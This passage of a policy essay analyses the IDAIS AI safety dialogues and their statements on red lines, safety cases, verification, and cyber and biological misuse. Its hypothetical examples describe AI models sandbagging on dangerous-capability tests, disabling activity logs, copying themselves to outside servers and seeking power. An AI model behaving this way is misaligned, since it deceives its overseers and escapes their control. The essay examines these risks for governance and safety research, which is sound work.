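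Pugwash's Soviet participants were also closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs, and Pugwash still seems to have helped with arms control. Ties to government can even be an advantage, since a dissident might speak more frankly than Xue Lan but could not take an argument to the State Council. Participants also do not have to rely on each other's candour for everything they discuss. If a Chinese researcher reports that a model deceived its testers, an American laboratory can repeat the experiment.

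The Chinese signatories have also gone beyond their leaders' usual public language. Chan points out in *China is scared of AI* (September 2026) that China's political leaders do not warn that AI could end humanity. The scientists who signed at Ditchley warned of an existential risk, so they were not simply repeating a slogan, though they may have had permission to say it.

Chan instead concludes from this gap that AI safety experts in general too often assume China shares their fears. He says Chinese companies have less computing power, so they think AI that rapidly improves itself is still far off. Officials worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that give the wrong answer about Taiwan, and anything that might set off unrest. If he is right, a statement signed by a few dozen invited experts could mislead Western readers about Chinese opinion even if every signatory was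 sincere.

Some evidence points the other way. In September 2026, Chinese think tanks and technology companies held unofficial talks with American counterparts. In *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, Olcott, Leahy and colleagues quote participants who found that both sides feared very powerful systems escaping human control. These participants were also a selected group, so the finding suggests that more Chinese experts are worried but doesn't show what the leadership thinks. Chan himself sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, above all in cybersecurity, which was half the subject of the London meeting. The signatures are good evidence that some well-connected Chinese experts worry about extreme risks, but much weaker evidence of what their government would agree to.

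### Political use of the talks

The last objection is that the Chinese government benefits from the dialogues whatever its scientists believe. China looks responsible when famous foreigners come to discuss safety there, as they have at two of the five dialogues. IDAIS reported that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines proposed in Beijing, but their enthusiasm didn't commit them to anything. Western companies might also come under pressure to slow down while Chinese ones catch up. The Straits Times notes that Beijing claims to take safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called for a slowdown in September 2026 but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world".

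The statements make the same demands of everyone rather than asking Western developers to stop alone, and the Venice and Shanghai signatories also wanted ways to verify that states and companies were complying. A rule that outsiders can check in both the United States and China would be hard to use to slow only one of them. Until such checks exist, though, the objection has some merit, because an American company that followed the Ditchley advice and moved a third of its research budget to safety could fall behind a Chinese rival that ignored it.

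Contact can also serve American interests. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former US officials think AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They meant official talks, but scientists who meet in private may learn similar things about the other side's fears. Chinese participants learn about American fears in the same way, so this argument is most persuasive to people who think both countries are safer when they understand each other.

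Suspicion of political motives also runs in the other direction. Xiao Qian is vice-dean of the institute at Tsinghua University that Xue Lan directs, and the institute took part in the unofficial talks of September 2026. She told Olcott and colleagues that Chinese safety experts wanted to work with the United States and that Amodei's essay had disappointed them. She thought he had made cooperation harder by tying safety to national security. Pugwash also met with distrust from both directions. Guest, Aird and Heide found that some people avoided its ideas because they thought it too friendly to communism, and others because they thought it too hostile.

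## What did the 2024 meetings in Beijing and Venice propose?

On 10 and 11 March 2024, a group meeting in Beijing defined five of the red lines that a smaller group of scientists at Ditchley Park had left undefined. The participants in Venice that September worked on enforcement and proposed an international body to prepare for AI emergencies, a duty on developers to prove that their most capable systems are safe, and research into ways of checking such claims.

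### The Beijing meeting and its hosts

English and Chinese accounts differ on who led the Beijing meeting. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* names the Safe AI Forum as host and the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) as its partner. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024), the "Institute of Wisdom" initiated the dialogue, with HongJiang Zhang and Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs. "Institute of Wisdom" is evidently a literal translation of Zhiyuan, BAAI's Chinese name, and Zhang was BAAI's founding chairman. A small American non-profit could hardly have brought senior Chinese officials to a closed meeting by itself, so BAAI's role was probably more than nominal.

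Tsinghua AIR counted over 30 experts at the meeting, and 24 people signed the statement. Thirteen of the 24 worked at Chinese institutions or companies, compared with four of 19 at Ditchley. Of the others, seven worked in North America, two at Oxford, one in Singapore and one, Fynn Heide, at the Safe AI Forum. The newsletter AI Safety in China mentions British government officials among the signatories, but this is probably a mistake, because the list IDAIS published shows no one in such a post.

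Four people signed as company executives, all from Chinese firms: Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance, Tian Tian of RealAI and Edward Tian of AsiaInfo. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic signed. The newsletter AI Safety in China called Zhang Peng's and Li Hang's signatures notable because neither had previously expressed major concerns about frontier AI risks. But it also pointed out that the statement is not binding, so their companies had not promised any particular safety measure.

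On the second day, the scientists met with company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI developer 01.AI. They discussed existential risk and the need for countries to cooperate.

### Five red lines

Stuart Russell later argued at a financial forum in Hong Kong that it is easier to list a few things nobody wants an AI system to do than to define "safe", because general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*). The Beijing signatories called their own list "non-exhaustive" and promised to add to it at later dialogues. Bengio expected governments to impose the red lines, according to a Financial Times report that the website Today in the Markets reposted.

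The red line on **autonomous replication or improvement** forbids any system that can copy or improve itself, or build new systems at least as capable as itself, without "explicit human approval and assistance". The "and" means that approval alone is not enough. If an engineer tells a model to train its own successor overnight and it finishes alone, she has approved the work, but the model has shown that it can improve itself without assistance. On a looser reading, she assisted by giving it the computers. The signatories did not say how much help counts or whose approval is needed, so the wording does not exclude approval and assistance from a thief who steals a model and helps it spread.

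The line on **power seeking** forbids systems from taking actions that "unduly increase" their own power and influence. The main difficulty is deciding what "unduly" means. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to make its website faster. If the agent rents another server within its budget, it has gained resources, but few people would object. If it also gives itself the administrator's password in case it is useful later, it has probably crossed the line. If it writes its manager a very persuasive request for a bigger budget, reasonable people could disagree. The wording also covers only the system's own power, so a system that helps a general carry out a coup may not cross this line.

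**Assisting weapon development** means substantially increasing people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Testing a model for this requires a comparison. For example, testers might compare plans written by biology students who used the model with plans written by students who had only a search engine. The result would depend on who was tested, because a model that helps students a great deal may not help scientists at a state laboratory at all. The signatories did not specify whose ability should be measured or how large an increase would count as substantial.

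"Design" is also a narrow word. A model that explained how to grow and spread a known pathogen would not help anyone design a weapon in the ordinary sense, although the clause about the conventions probably covers that case. Nuclear weapons have no similar clause. But the rule literally applies to every "actor", including governments. The United States or China would then cross the line by using AI to design a better warhead, and neither government is likely to accept that reading.

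The line on **cyberattacks** forbids systems that can "autonomously execute" attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A model that breaks into a hospital group's network by itself and stops operations for a week would clearly cross it. The signatories did not say how large a financial loss counts as serious, or whether an attack is autonomous when a person picks the target and the model does everything else. A model that guides a criminal through an attack step by step is outside the rule, because the criminal carries it out. The weapons rule, by contrast, mainly covers models that help people. The cyberattack rule would also affect defenders, since a security firm that tests its clients' networks would want a model with the same ability the rule forbids.

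The line on **deception** protects the other four. It forbids systems that can "consistently" mislead their designers or regulators about how likely or able they are to cross another line. Suppose a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately gives wrong answers about pathogens, so the testers conclude that it lacks the knowledge to help anyone make a weapon and approve its release. The model has crossed the line if it can do this reliably, but probably not if it succeeds only once in 50 attempts, even though one success at the wrong moment might be enough to cause a disaster. Lies to customers, or to regulators about unrelated matters, don't count.

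Testing for deception is hard because a system that deceives well will pass. Researchers can avoid this problem only when they already know the truth. For example, they could teach a model a dangerous skill and then see whether it hides the skill from a second team.

The five rules also differ in whether they forbid an ability or an action. The rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception cover what a system is "able to" do, while the rule on power seeking covers what it does. FAR.AI's summary instead describes a ban on systems that *can* seek power. The difference matters for a model that can attack a network but refuses every request to do so. A ban on the action would let its developer release it, but a ban on the ability arguably would not, because someone could retrain the model to comply. A ban on abilities is safer for that reason, but it would also rule out many useful models.

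Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended and signed, said there had been "remarkable agreement" about the red lines, Silicon UK reported. Experts at other meetings have found agreement harder. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas where participants in a series of discussions saw a need for red lines, but cautions that not everyone agreed on the specific lines. Three of the areas (loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks) overlap with the Beijing list. The other four are large-scale manipulation and children's safety, AI control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and human rights. China and Western countries would find it especially hard to agree on the last two, so the Beijing group may have reached agreement partly because its list was short.

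### How the Beijing signatories hoped to keep systems behind the lines

The Beijing statement includes a brief plan for enforcement. The signatories repeated the Ditchley call for registration and extended it to training runs above a certain size. A government would then know about a powerful model before it existed, in time to ask questions or stop the work. The signatories also wanted governments to have "levers" to stop people distributing or operating dangerous models.

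Their most forceful proposal was to deny access to global markets to any country without adequate rules against crossing the red lines. Countries would adopt similar rules, and an international audit would decide whether each country's were good enough. The audit would examine the rules rather than the companies. If a country required no safety tests, it would fail, and none of its AI companies could sell abroad, even those that test their models carefully. A careless company in a country with excellent rules could keep selling until its own regulator caught it.

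The threat of closed markets would put the most pressure on small countries that depend on exports. The United States and China, whose compliance matters most, could ignore it most easily because they have huge markets of their own. The signatories did not say who would carry out the audit or who would close the markets.

The signatories asked for multilateral institutions to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human beings. These institutions would have enforcement powers and a duty to share the benefits of AGI widely. The signatories also wanted researchers to make the red lines testable before there was a serious risk of crossing them, which implies that the five definitions were not yet precise enough to enforce. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and the signatories suggested rigorous tests, quantitative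 guarantees and mathematical proofs as evidence.

For researchers, they proposed exchange visits, conferences and more money, and they repeated the Ditchley demand that a third of AI research budgets go to safety. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that HongJiang Zhang publicly called for at least 10 or 15 per cent later that month. He compared this with makers of nuclear plant equipment, who he said spend 95 per cent of their research and development budgets on safety. The newsletter also noted that Ya-Qin Zhang had publicly supported a minimum below a third. Both men had signed two statements calling for a third. They may have thought a lower figure easier to achieve, but a signature on a joint statement is only rough evidence of what the signatory would ask for alone.

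In interviews and speeches that month, Xue Lan, the Tsinghua governance scholar, called for a ban on military uses of AI, which the statement's signatories had not mentioned. He also suggested that, because countries share an obvious interest in not losing control of AI, they could agree on minimum rules for that, as they do for civil aviation safety, while each regulates everyday uses at home.

AI Safety in China translates the statement's Chinese title as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", which does not mention red lines. The word translated as "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", and Tsinghua AIR, in its English account, calls the meeting a dialogue on AI *security*. A Chinese official could therefore support the document's title while thinking mainly of hacking or data leaks.

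### The Venice meeting

The third dialogue took place in September 2024 at the Casa dei Tre Oci, a Venice building owned by the billionaire Nicolas Berggruen, according to Portside's *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’*, a reprint of a New York Times report. His think tank, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the event, and the institute's president, Dawn Nakagawa, took part and signed the statement.

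Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, all among the best-known participants, joined remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR. The last three were among the Chinese participants with the most experience of government or international policy. Besides Mary Robinson, the guests on the second day included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee that writes European standards for AI. All three guests signed.

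One copy of the website lists 31 signatories of the Venice statement, while another, at FAR.AI, lists 33. The additional two are Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Zhang convened the meeting and appears in the photographs from it, so his absence from the shorter list is probably an oversight. Both lists include Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI.

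FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, describes the aim of the Venice meeting as finding ways to enforce the Beijing red lines. The signatories mention the red lines only briefly and, despite the promise made in Beijing, do not redefine them or add to them. They write instead about who should monitor developers, what developers should have to prove and how anyone could check it.

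The signatories called AI safety a "global public good", an economists' term for something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it. If one country prevents a runaway AI system, every other country is safer too. But each country is tempted to leave the work to others, especially when precautions might slow its own companies down. The signatories therefore wanted governments to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition to build more capable systems.

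The magazine Noema called the result the first consensus between leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. That is true only in a narrow sense, because many of the same people had already agreed on regulation at Ditchley and in Beijing. The article's author co-founded the Berggruen Institute.

### Emergency preparedness agreements and institutions

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield explained the need for the first proposal by asking the New York Times "who are you going to call?" if researchers found in six months that models were starting to improve themselves. She believed no plan existed for getting such systems under control.

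The Venice signatories wanted each country first to set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. Developers would register their models with this authority, disclose information about them and report incidents. An international body would then bring the national authorities together, help them agree on a global contingency plan, and ensure that each country took a minimum set of precautions.

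The precautions include tripwires, a term the signatories did not define. A tripwire is ordinarily a warning sign that triggers a response agreed on in advance. The New York Times gave two examples: a system that could copy itself and one that could intentionally deceive its creators. Suppose self-copying is an agreed tripwire, and a Canadian developer finds that its new model has copied itself to a server outside the company. The developer reports this to the Canadian authority. Under the contingency plan, the developer must pause the model, and Canada must warn the other authorities within a day. They search their own registers for similar models and ask those developers to run the same test. Without the agreement, Canada might hesitate to tell anyone, and other countries might have no authorities to warn.

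The New York Times added that governments would need a way to discuss risks without forcing companies to give their secrets to competitors. In this example, Canada could describe the test and its result without revealing how the company had trained the model.

Over time, the international body could also set standards for checking that countries enforced their rules. Countries would hold each other to those standards with rewards and penalties, and the signatories again suggested using access to markets for this. They called the body a first step. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime that would prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

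Futurism, a technology news site, observed that the signatories didn't say whether the new body would be part of the United Nations. A UN body would include nearly every country but might take years to agree on anything, while a smaller group of countries could act faster but would have to decide whom to leave out. The signatories wrote that the body "would ensure" that states took precautions but gave it no power to overrule a state that refused.

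Futurism also found the statement vague about what the risks are and how they would come about. This criticism is fair if the Venice text is read alone. The Beijing definitions partly address it by describing what a dangerous system would do, but neither group explained in detail how a system would come to do it.

### One developer's path through the safety assurance framework

The second proposal, the most detailed, builds on responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies voluntarily promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. The Venice signatories wanted governments to replace these separate promises with a common requirement.

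A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, is training a model that is unusually good at biology. The government requires regular tests for dangerous abilities. It has also set an early-warning threshold, which IDAIS defines as a level of ability at which a model may cross or come close to a red line. In this example, the threshold is a score of 50 per cent on difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. Halfway through training, the model scores 30 per cent, so Larkfield needs to do only limited testing. Two months later, it scores 55 per cent. The model has not necessarily crossed the red line on weapons, but Larkfield must now meet a much higher standard.

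More tests would not be enough. The signatories thought that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Suppose Larkfield's staff try 3,000 times to make the model explain how to build a biological weapon, and it refuses every time. They can be about 95 per cent confident that it would comply in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts, provided that their attempts resemble those of real attackers. If it receives a million such requests after release, it could still comply with almost 1,000 of them.

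Larkfield therefore has to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Engineers in other dangerous industries already write them. Larkfield might argue that the model answers at most one dangerous request in 1,000 and that a separate filter misses at most one dangerous answer in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, a dangerous answer gets through at most once in 100,000 requests. To show the same thing by testing the whole system, Larkfield would need to make about 300,000 dangerous requests without a dangerous answer getting through.

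The reviewers would scrutinize the word "unrelated". If one trick, such as writing the request in code, defeats both the model and the filter, the true rate could be close to one in 1,000. A safety case makes that assumption explicit so that others can challenge it. Larkfield would also have to describe how it runs itself, for example whether managers earn bonuses for releasing models early and who can stop a release.

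Independent auditors then check Larkfield's claims before release, with access to its staff, systems and records. The government could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before Larkfield trains the model further or releases it. The signatories wrote that states "should" require audits but only that they "could" require this approval. In a country that didn't require approval, auditors might confirm that Larkfield had reported its figures honestly without anyone being responsible for deciding whether the figures were good enough.

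Larkfield must still monitor the model's behaviour after release, partly because the model may interact with other AI systems in ways nobody tested. Software also checks whether the safety case's assumptions still hold, and shuts the model down safely if they do not. For example, if the safety case covered only written answers and a customer connected the model to laboratory robots, the software should shut the model down. These checks work only while someone runs the software, so Larkfield would have trouble writing a convincing safety case for a model that anyone could download and alter.

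If Larkfield wants to sell in a second country, the two governments should recognise each other's frameworks so that it does not have to prove everything again. If one of its engineers finds a flaw that her managers want to ignore, she might have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do. The signatories suggested such a duty as one way states could change the profession's norms.

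Timing is a weak point in the framework. In the summary of their proposals, the signatories asked for a safety case before *deployment*, but they later wrote that developers must show that the systems they "develop or deploy" will not cross red lines. For weapons, a check before release may be early enough, because the public cannot misuse a model that is still inside the company. However, a model that can copy itself could escape during training, before Larkfield had submitted anything. Expert approval before further training would deal with that risk, but the signatories left that measure optional.

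It is also unclear what would convince "the scientific community". AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous advanced systems are, so a case that satisfied one panel might not satisfy another. The published statement requires a design that is "safe" without specifying an acceptable level of risk. Noema printed a different definition, under which developers would show transparently that the design "achieves a low probability of harm". This definition allows for some remaining risk but does not specify how low the probability should be.

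This standard is higher than the one from Beijing, where the signatories accepted rigorous tests as one way for a developer to prove its case. Six months later, they no longer thought tests could do so for the most advanced systems.

### Research on safety and verification

The third proposal is for governments, philanthropists, companies and experts to set up Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would support research around the world. In the summary, the signatories name only governments and philanthropists as funders, for the sake of independence, but they add companies in the detailed section. They do not explain how the funds would stay independent of AI companies that contributed to them.

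The copies of the statement also differ on how large the funds should become. In the IDAIS text, they should grow to "a significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development, while Noema's version sets the target at a third. The bilingual text at Tsinghua AIR matches the IDAIS text in both languages, so Noema probably printed an earlier draft, whose specific target the participants or organisers later softened. In Beijing, the signatories had instead asked for a third of developers' and public funders' own budgets, money that a company could spend on its own staff.

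Part of the money would pay for research into verification, meaning ways for outsiders to check a safety claim without learning the secrets behind it. The signatories expected that governments would first be able to check a developer's test results and whether the safeguards in its safety case were in place, and might later be able to check claims by other governments.

They named three kinds of method: inspections of companies by independent auditors, software that keeps an audit trail (a record of what developers did to a model and when), and checking mechanisms built into chips. A chip might, for example, keep a secure record of how much computing it had done, which would show whether a training run was as small as its developer claimed, without revealing the model.

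### Who would check a rival's claims

The Venice statement suggests several ways to verify a country's claims about its AI development. If China declared that none of its companies had trained a model above an agreed size and the United States did not believe it, the international body could set verification standards and use them to check, states could check one another directly, or independent auditors could check on behalf of both. The signatories did not choose among these options or say who would settle a dispute between the inspectors and the Chinese government.

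The American and Chinese governments would each suspect the other's inspectors of spying in its data centres. An international body could use staff from other countries instead, but both governments would have to let them in and accept their findings. Chips with built-in mechanisms would require fewer visits, but a government might suspect that a chip designed in the rival country was reporting more than it should. To address that suspicion, the signatories proposed that researchers from several countries develop the methods together and try to break them.

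Checking a declared training run is also easier than proving there are no secret ones. Inspectors can compare a declaration with the records of the chips involved. To rule out an undeclared run, they would need to know about every large collection of chips in the country, including any the government had hidden.

The signatories were cautious about states verifying each other's claims, at least in English. They wrote that research should allow states to verify claims by developers "and potentially other states". The official Chinese translation omits "potentially", though both versions later say only that the methods *may* one day allow states to check each other. The Chinese version is weaker on how soon AI systems will match or surpass human intelligence. In English, many experts believe such systems will arrive "imminently", while in Chinese they believe only that the systems will arrive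 sooner than the coming decades.

To show that rivals can agree on verification, the signatories pointed out that trusted methods had allowed states to reach international agreements before, despite political tensions. They gave no example, but nuclear arms control is the obvious one. Inspectors there could count missiles and silos, which are large and hard to move. A trained model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, so AI inspectors would have to concentrate on chips and data centres, where they would learn little about a model that had already been copied elsewhere.

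## What did the meetings in Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026 propose?

The signatories in Beijing and Venice had written mainly about AI systems that might exist one day. The group that met in Shanghai in July 2025 wrote that some systems already worked against their developers' attempts to control them. Nine months later, the London signatories wrote mostly about people who might use AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons.

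### The Shanghai meeting and its hosts

The fourth dialogue ended on 25 July 2025, the day before the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main AI event, opened in the same city. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech. Several people from the dialogue stayed on to speak, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue about the conference. Hinton and Bengio gave keynote speeches, and Yao, Stuart Russell and Gillian Hadfield sat on a panel with Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The timing saved some guests a second trip and gave them a much larger audience than the closed dialogue could.

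It also confused reporters. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* says the statement, which Chinese media call the "Shanghai Consensus", was drafted at WAIC itself. It also describes the text as the first global call to keep AI under human control, although the Ditchley signatories had asked for much the same thing in 2023.

Concordia AI thinks the trip to Shanghai was Hinton's first visit to China. If so, he must have taken part in the 2024 Beijing dialogue from abroad. The governance experts in Shanghai included Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who had joined the Venice meeting remotely.

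On 24 July, during the dialogue, Hinton met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes this as a meeting with experts attending the conference, and Concordia AI adds that Yao, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie of Microsoft attended. IDAIS reports that the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives but does not name them. That was probably a different occasion, since Schmidt and Mundie did not sign the statement and Hinton signed it only on the 25th, according to an account on NetEase, a Chinese web portal.

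Andrew Yao was both a founding convener and the dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, one of the two Chinese hosts. The institute's other two signatories, Xu Wei and He Tianxing, also work at the Tsinghua institute that Yao heads.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the other host, had its own safety programme. Zhou's "45-degree law" holds that safety should improve in step with capability, which would trace a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) describes students at the laboratory using automated attacks to find weaknesses in widely used language models. At WAIC, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines and earlier warning signs for dangers that included deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons. An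 accompanying technical report describes tests of 18 advanced models against these red lines and warning signs. The laboratory was already doing some of what the statement's signatories ask of developers. Concordia AI is not a detached observer, because its chief executive, Brian Tse, also signed the Shanghai statement.

The organisers list 32 signatories. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports only Hinton and 20 others, perhaps from an early or partial list. Fifteen of the 32 came from China, counting Fu Ying, who is listed without an employer. None came from the Beijing Academy of AI, although its people had signed all three earlier statements. This may be simply because the host city changed. The Americans included Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and was then also an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. Three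 of SAIF's own staff also signed.

### Deception by existing systems

The Shanghai statement's central claim is that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Researchers need different tests for capability and propensity. Suppose a company runs software that records everything its AI agent does. If a tester orders the agent to switch off the recording and it succeeds, the agent has the capability. If it switches off the recording unprompted, because the software was slowing down its task, it has also shown a propensity.

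Propensity is the more disturbing finding and the harder one to establish, because researchers usually have to build a situation that gives a model both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. If the agent turns off the recording in four of 100 such trials, a sceptic can argue that the model was continuing a story in which the researchers had made misbehaviour the obvious next step. A defender can reply that the motive hardly matters, because the recording is off either way. Their underlying disagreement is about how well behaviour in an artificial test predicts behaviour in ordinary use.

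According to IDAIS, the signatories supported their claim with several examples and case studies. Such evidence can show that a behaviour occurs but is little help in estimating how often. It is enough to support a claim about "some" systems, and the signatories claimed no more than that about the present.

They were more tentative about the future, writing of growing evidence that advanced systems *may* deceive people and escape their control. The second claim follows from the first only if models become much more capable and developers either fail to train the tendency out of them or only teach them to hide it. Concordia AI found much of the Shanghai text familiar from earlier dialogues but noticed that those had placed the risks largely in the future. It read the change as a sign of greater urgency.

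The Shanghai claim doesn't mean that any system had crossed the Beijing red line on deception. An agent that turns off a log in four of 100 trials has undermined its developer's control, but it hasn't consistently misled anyone about weapons or self-replication.

### The three Shanghai demands

The first demand is that governments require developers to evaluate their models rigorously before release, have people deliberately try to make the models misbehave (red-teaming), and monitor the models before and after release. The account on NetEase adds that outside parties should carry out some of the evaluations.

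Tests are a poor remedy for deception because an agent that deceives well will pass them, but monitoring after release helps. Suppose an agent never disables its log in 1,000 test tasks but does so once in every 1,000 real ones. Over a million real tasks, a monitor outside the agent's control would find about 1,000 cases. The developer would learn that the agent misbehaves and that the original tests were misleading. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, which is too late if the first failure could cause a catastrophe. This is presumably why the Venice signatories had asked for a safety case instead of more tests.

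The second demand is for "global verifiable red lines", meaning actions that AI systems must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI describes these lines as behavioural, whereas several of the Beijing rules forbade abilities. An inspector still needs to know what a model is capable of to predict whether it will ever copy itself.

The third proposal is for research into systems that are safe by design, with safety built in from the start. At present, developers typically train a capable model first and then train it to refuse harmful requests, and those refusals are often easy to remove.

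One project at the Shanghai AI Laboratory suggests what this might involve. Researchers there check code that AI agents produce using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. If the specification says that a payment program must never send money twice, a successful proof rules that out for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. The hard part is writing the specification. "Never deceives its users" is harder to specify than "never sends money twice", and a proof gives no protection against anything the specification leaves out.

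### The London meeting

The fifth dialogue took place from 17 to 19 April 2026 at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. SAIF's partner, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, already worked with Chinese institutions. During the 2025 WAIC, it helped run a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, together with Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Tsinghua centres. In March 2026, according to Tsinghua University, Fynn Heide led a SAIF delegation to Yao's college there.

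The signatories argue that AI lets people with little skill cause harm that once took specialists, and lets skilled people do more damage than before. For example, a teenager who could not previously break into a company's network might now manage it, and an experienced gang that used to attack one hospital at a time might attack 200 at once.

The two effects need different responses, and the London priorities cover both. Identity checks and refusals may stop the teenager, who relies on the model's help. The gang can get around these measures by buying stolen accounts or altering a downloadable model, so hospitals need better defences whatever the developers do.

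### Priorities for cyberattacks

Tsinghua AIR's copy of the statement lists six priorities for addressing cyberattacks. The signatories call them necessary but not sufficient. Several of the priorities work in sequence.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can discover serious flaws in widely used software, and that this puts it above a threshold of cyber ability already agreed by governments and developers. The developer must then test the model further and delay its general release. Meanwhile, it gives early access to defenders whose identity it has checked, such as the firms that maintain operating systems. They use the model to find 400 flaws and repair 300 of them in eight weeks. The other 100 are still unrepaired when the developer releases the model, and an attacker could find them. The developer verifies the identity of anyone who wants the model's most dangerous abilities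 and watches for misuse.

Whether the plan works depends on how much defenders can fix during the delay. Some flaws will outlast any reasonable delay. For example, an old hospital scanner may run software that nobody maintains. The signatories therefore want governments to strengthen critical infrastructure urgently and to fund slower improvements, such as replacing old systems and rewriting software in memory-safe languages, which prevent a common type of programming error that attackers exploit. The signatories also recommend formal verification and using AI for defence.

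The delay matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot recall them or check who uses them, so defenders can get a head start only before release.

The signatories want a "legal compact" to set these thresholds because they do not trust voluntary promises alone. They don't explain what a compact is, and it could be a contract between a government and a company, a national law or a treaty. Each would bind different parties. A contract with American developers, for instance, would not delay a Chinese model.

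The signatories say the leading countries in AI should each build their own capacity to evaluate AI systems' cyberattack abilities, so that they do not have to rely on the word of a developer or another government. They also call for arrangements between those countries to share signs of AI-enabled attacks, and would welcome cooperation between developers and Interpol.

This may be the hardest of the six for the United States and China to carry out. A government loses little by telling a rival that a criminal group is using certain accounts, but if it reveals a flaw that nobody has repaired, the rival could use that flaw in an attack. A government that uses such flaws for its own spying may also not want them repaired. The signatories do not discuss which kinds of information the two countries should share.

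### Priorities for biological misuse

The biological half of the statement describes the same trend moving more slowly. The signatories wrote that in two years, frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments had failed. In controlled studies, AI systems helped people write virology protocols substantially more than the internet alone did. By mid-2025, they could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. Genome language models, which learn from genetic sequences as chatbots learn from text, had produced new organisms that could live.

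Each finding concerns a part of the work an attacker would have to do. Someone with a good protocol still needs materials, equipment and enough manual skill to carry it out. A model that helps them with some steps may leave them stuck at another. The signatories allowed for this when they wrote that AI *may* soon enable many more people to attempt attacks causing mass casualties.

NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, makes a similar argument about easier access and greater potential harm in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. It calls the timeline uncertain.

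The London signatories treat closed and open-weight models differently. A developer that runs a closed model on its own computers can check who is using it, monitor their requests and train it to refuse harmful ones. These measures mostly fail once other people can run the model on their own machines. For open-weight models, the signatories therefore recommend removing dangerous biological information from the training data. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning this information, whereas refusal training leaves it in the model and tries to keep people from reaching it.

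An attacker who has the filtered-out data could still train the model on it later. The signatories accept that filtering alone is not a lasting solution and expect it only to slow the spread of these abilities. They also want governments to help secure the most worrying pathogen datasets, which would make the attacker's extra training harder. Filtering also affects honest users, because a model that knows less about dangerous viruses is less useful to a vaccine researcher. Until wider defences improve, the signatories would restrict the most dangerous abilities and datasets to vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions.

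They propose evaluating models under an oversight system modelled on biosafety levels, which determine what precautions a laboratory must take with a given pathogen. The authorities would have early access to models that might provide dangerous biological help, so that developers would not make the most serious decisions alone. Tests would measure separately how much a model helps experts and how much it helps non-experts. The signatories of the Beijing red line on weapons had not specified whose ability testers should measure, and this proposal partly fills that gap.

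The most concrete demand is for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Laboratories commonly buy genetic material from companies that make it to order. A company that screens checks whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and who is ordering it. If 30 countries required screening and one did not, an attacker would order from a company in that country. The measure therefore requires coordination between countries, unlike better air filters in hospitals, which protect people wherever they are installed.

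The signatories also want governments to invest in detecting and containing outbreaks, especially in regions with weak biosecurity, and to arrange the research so that it does not help attackers.

### Cyber as a warning

The London signatories thought it was already too late to prevent all the damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks. They thought biological threats were developing more slowly, so governments still had time to build defences before they needed them. They concluded that governments should also prepare early for later risks, including loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

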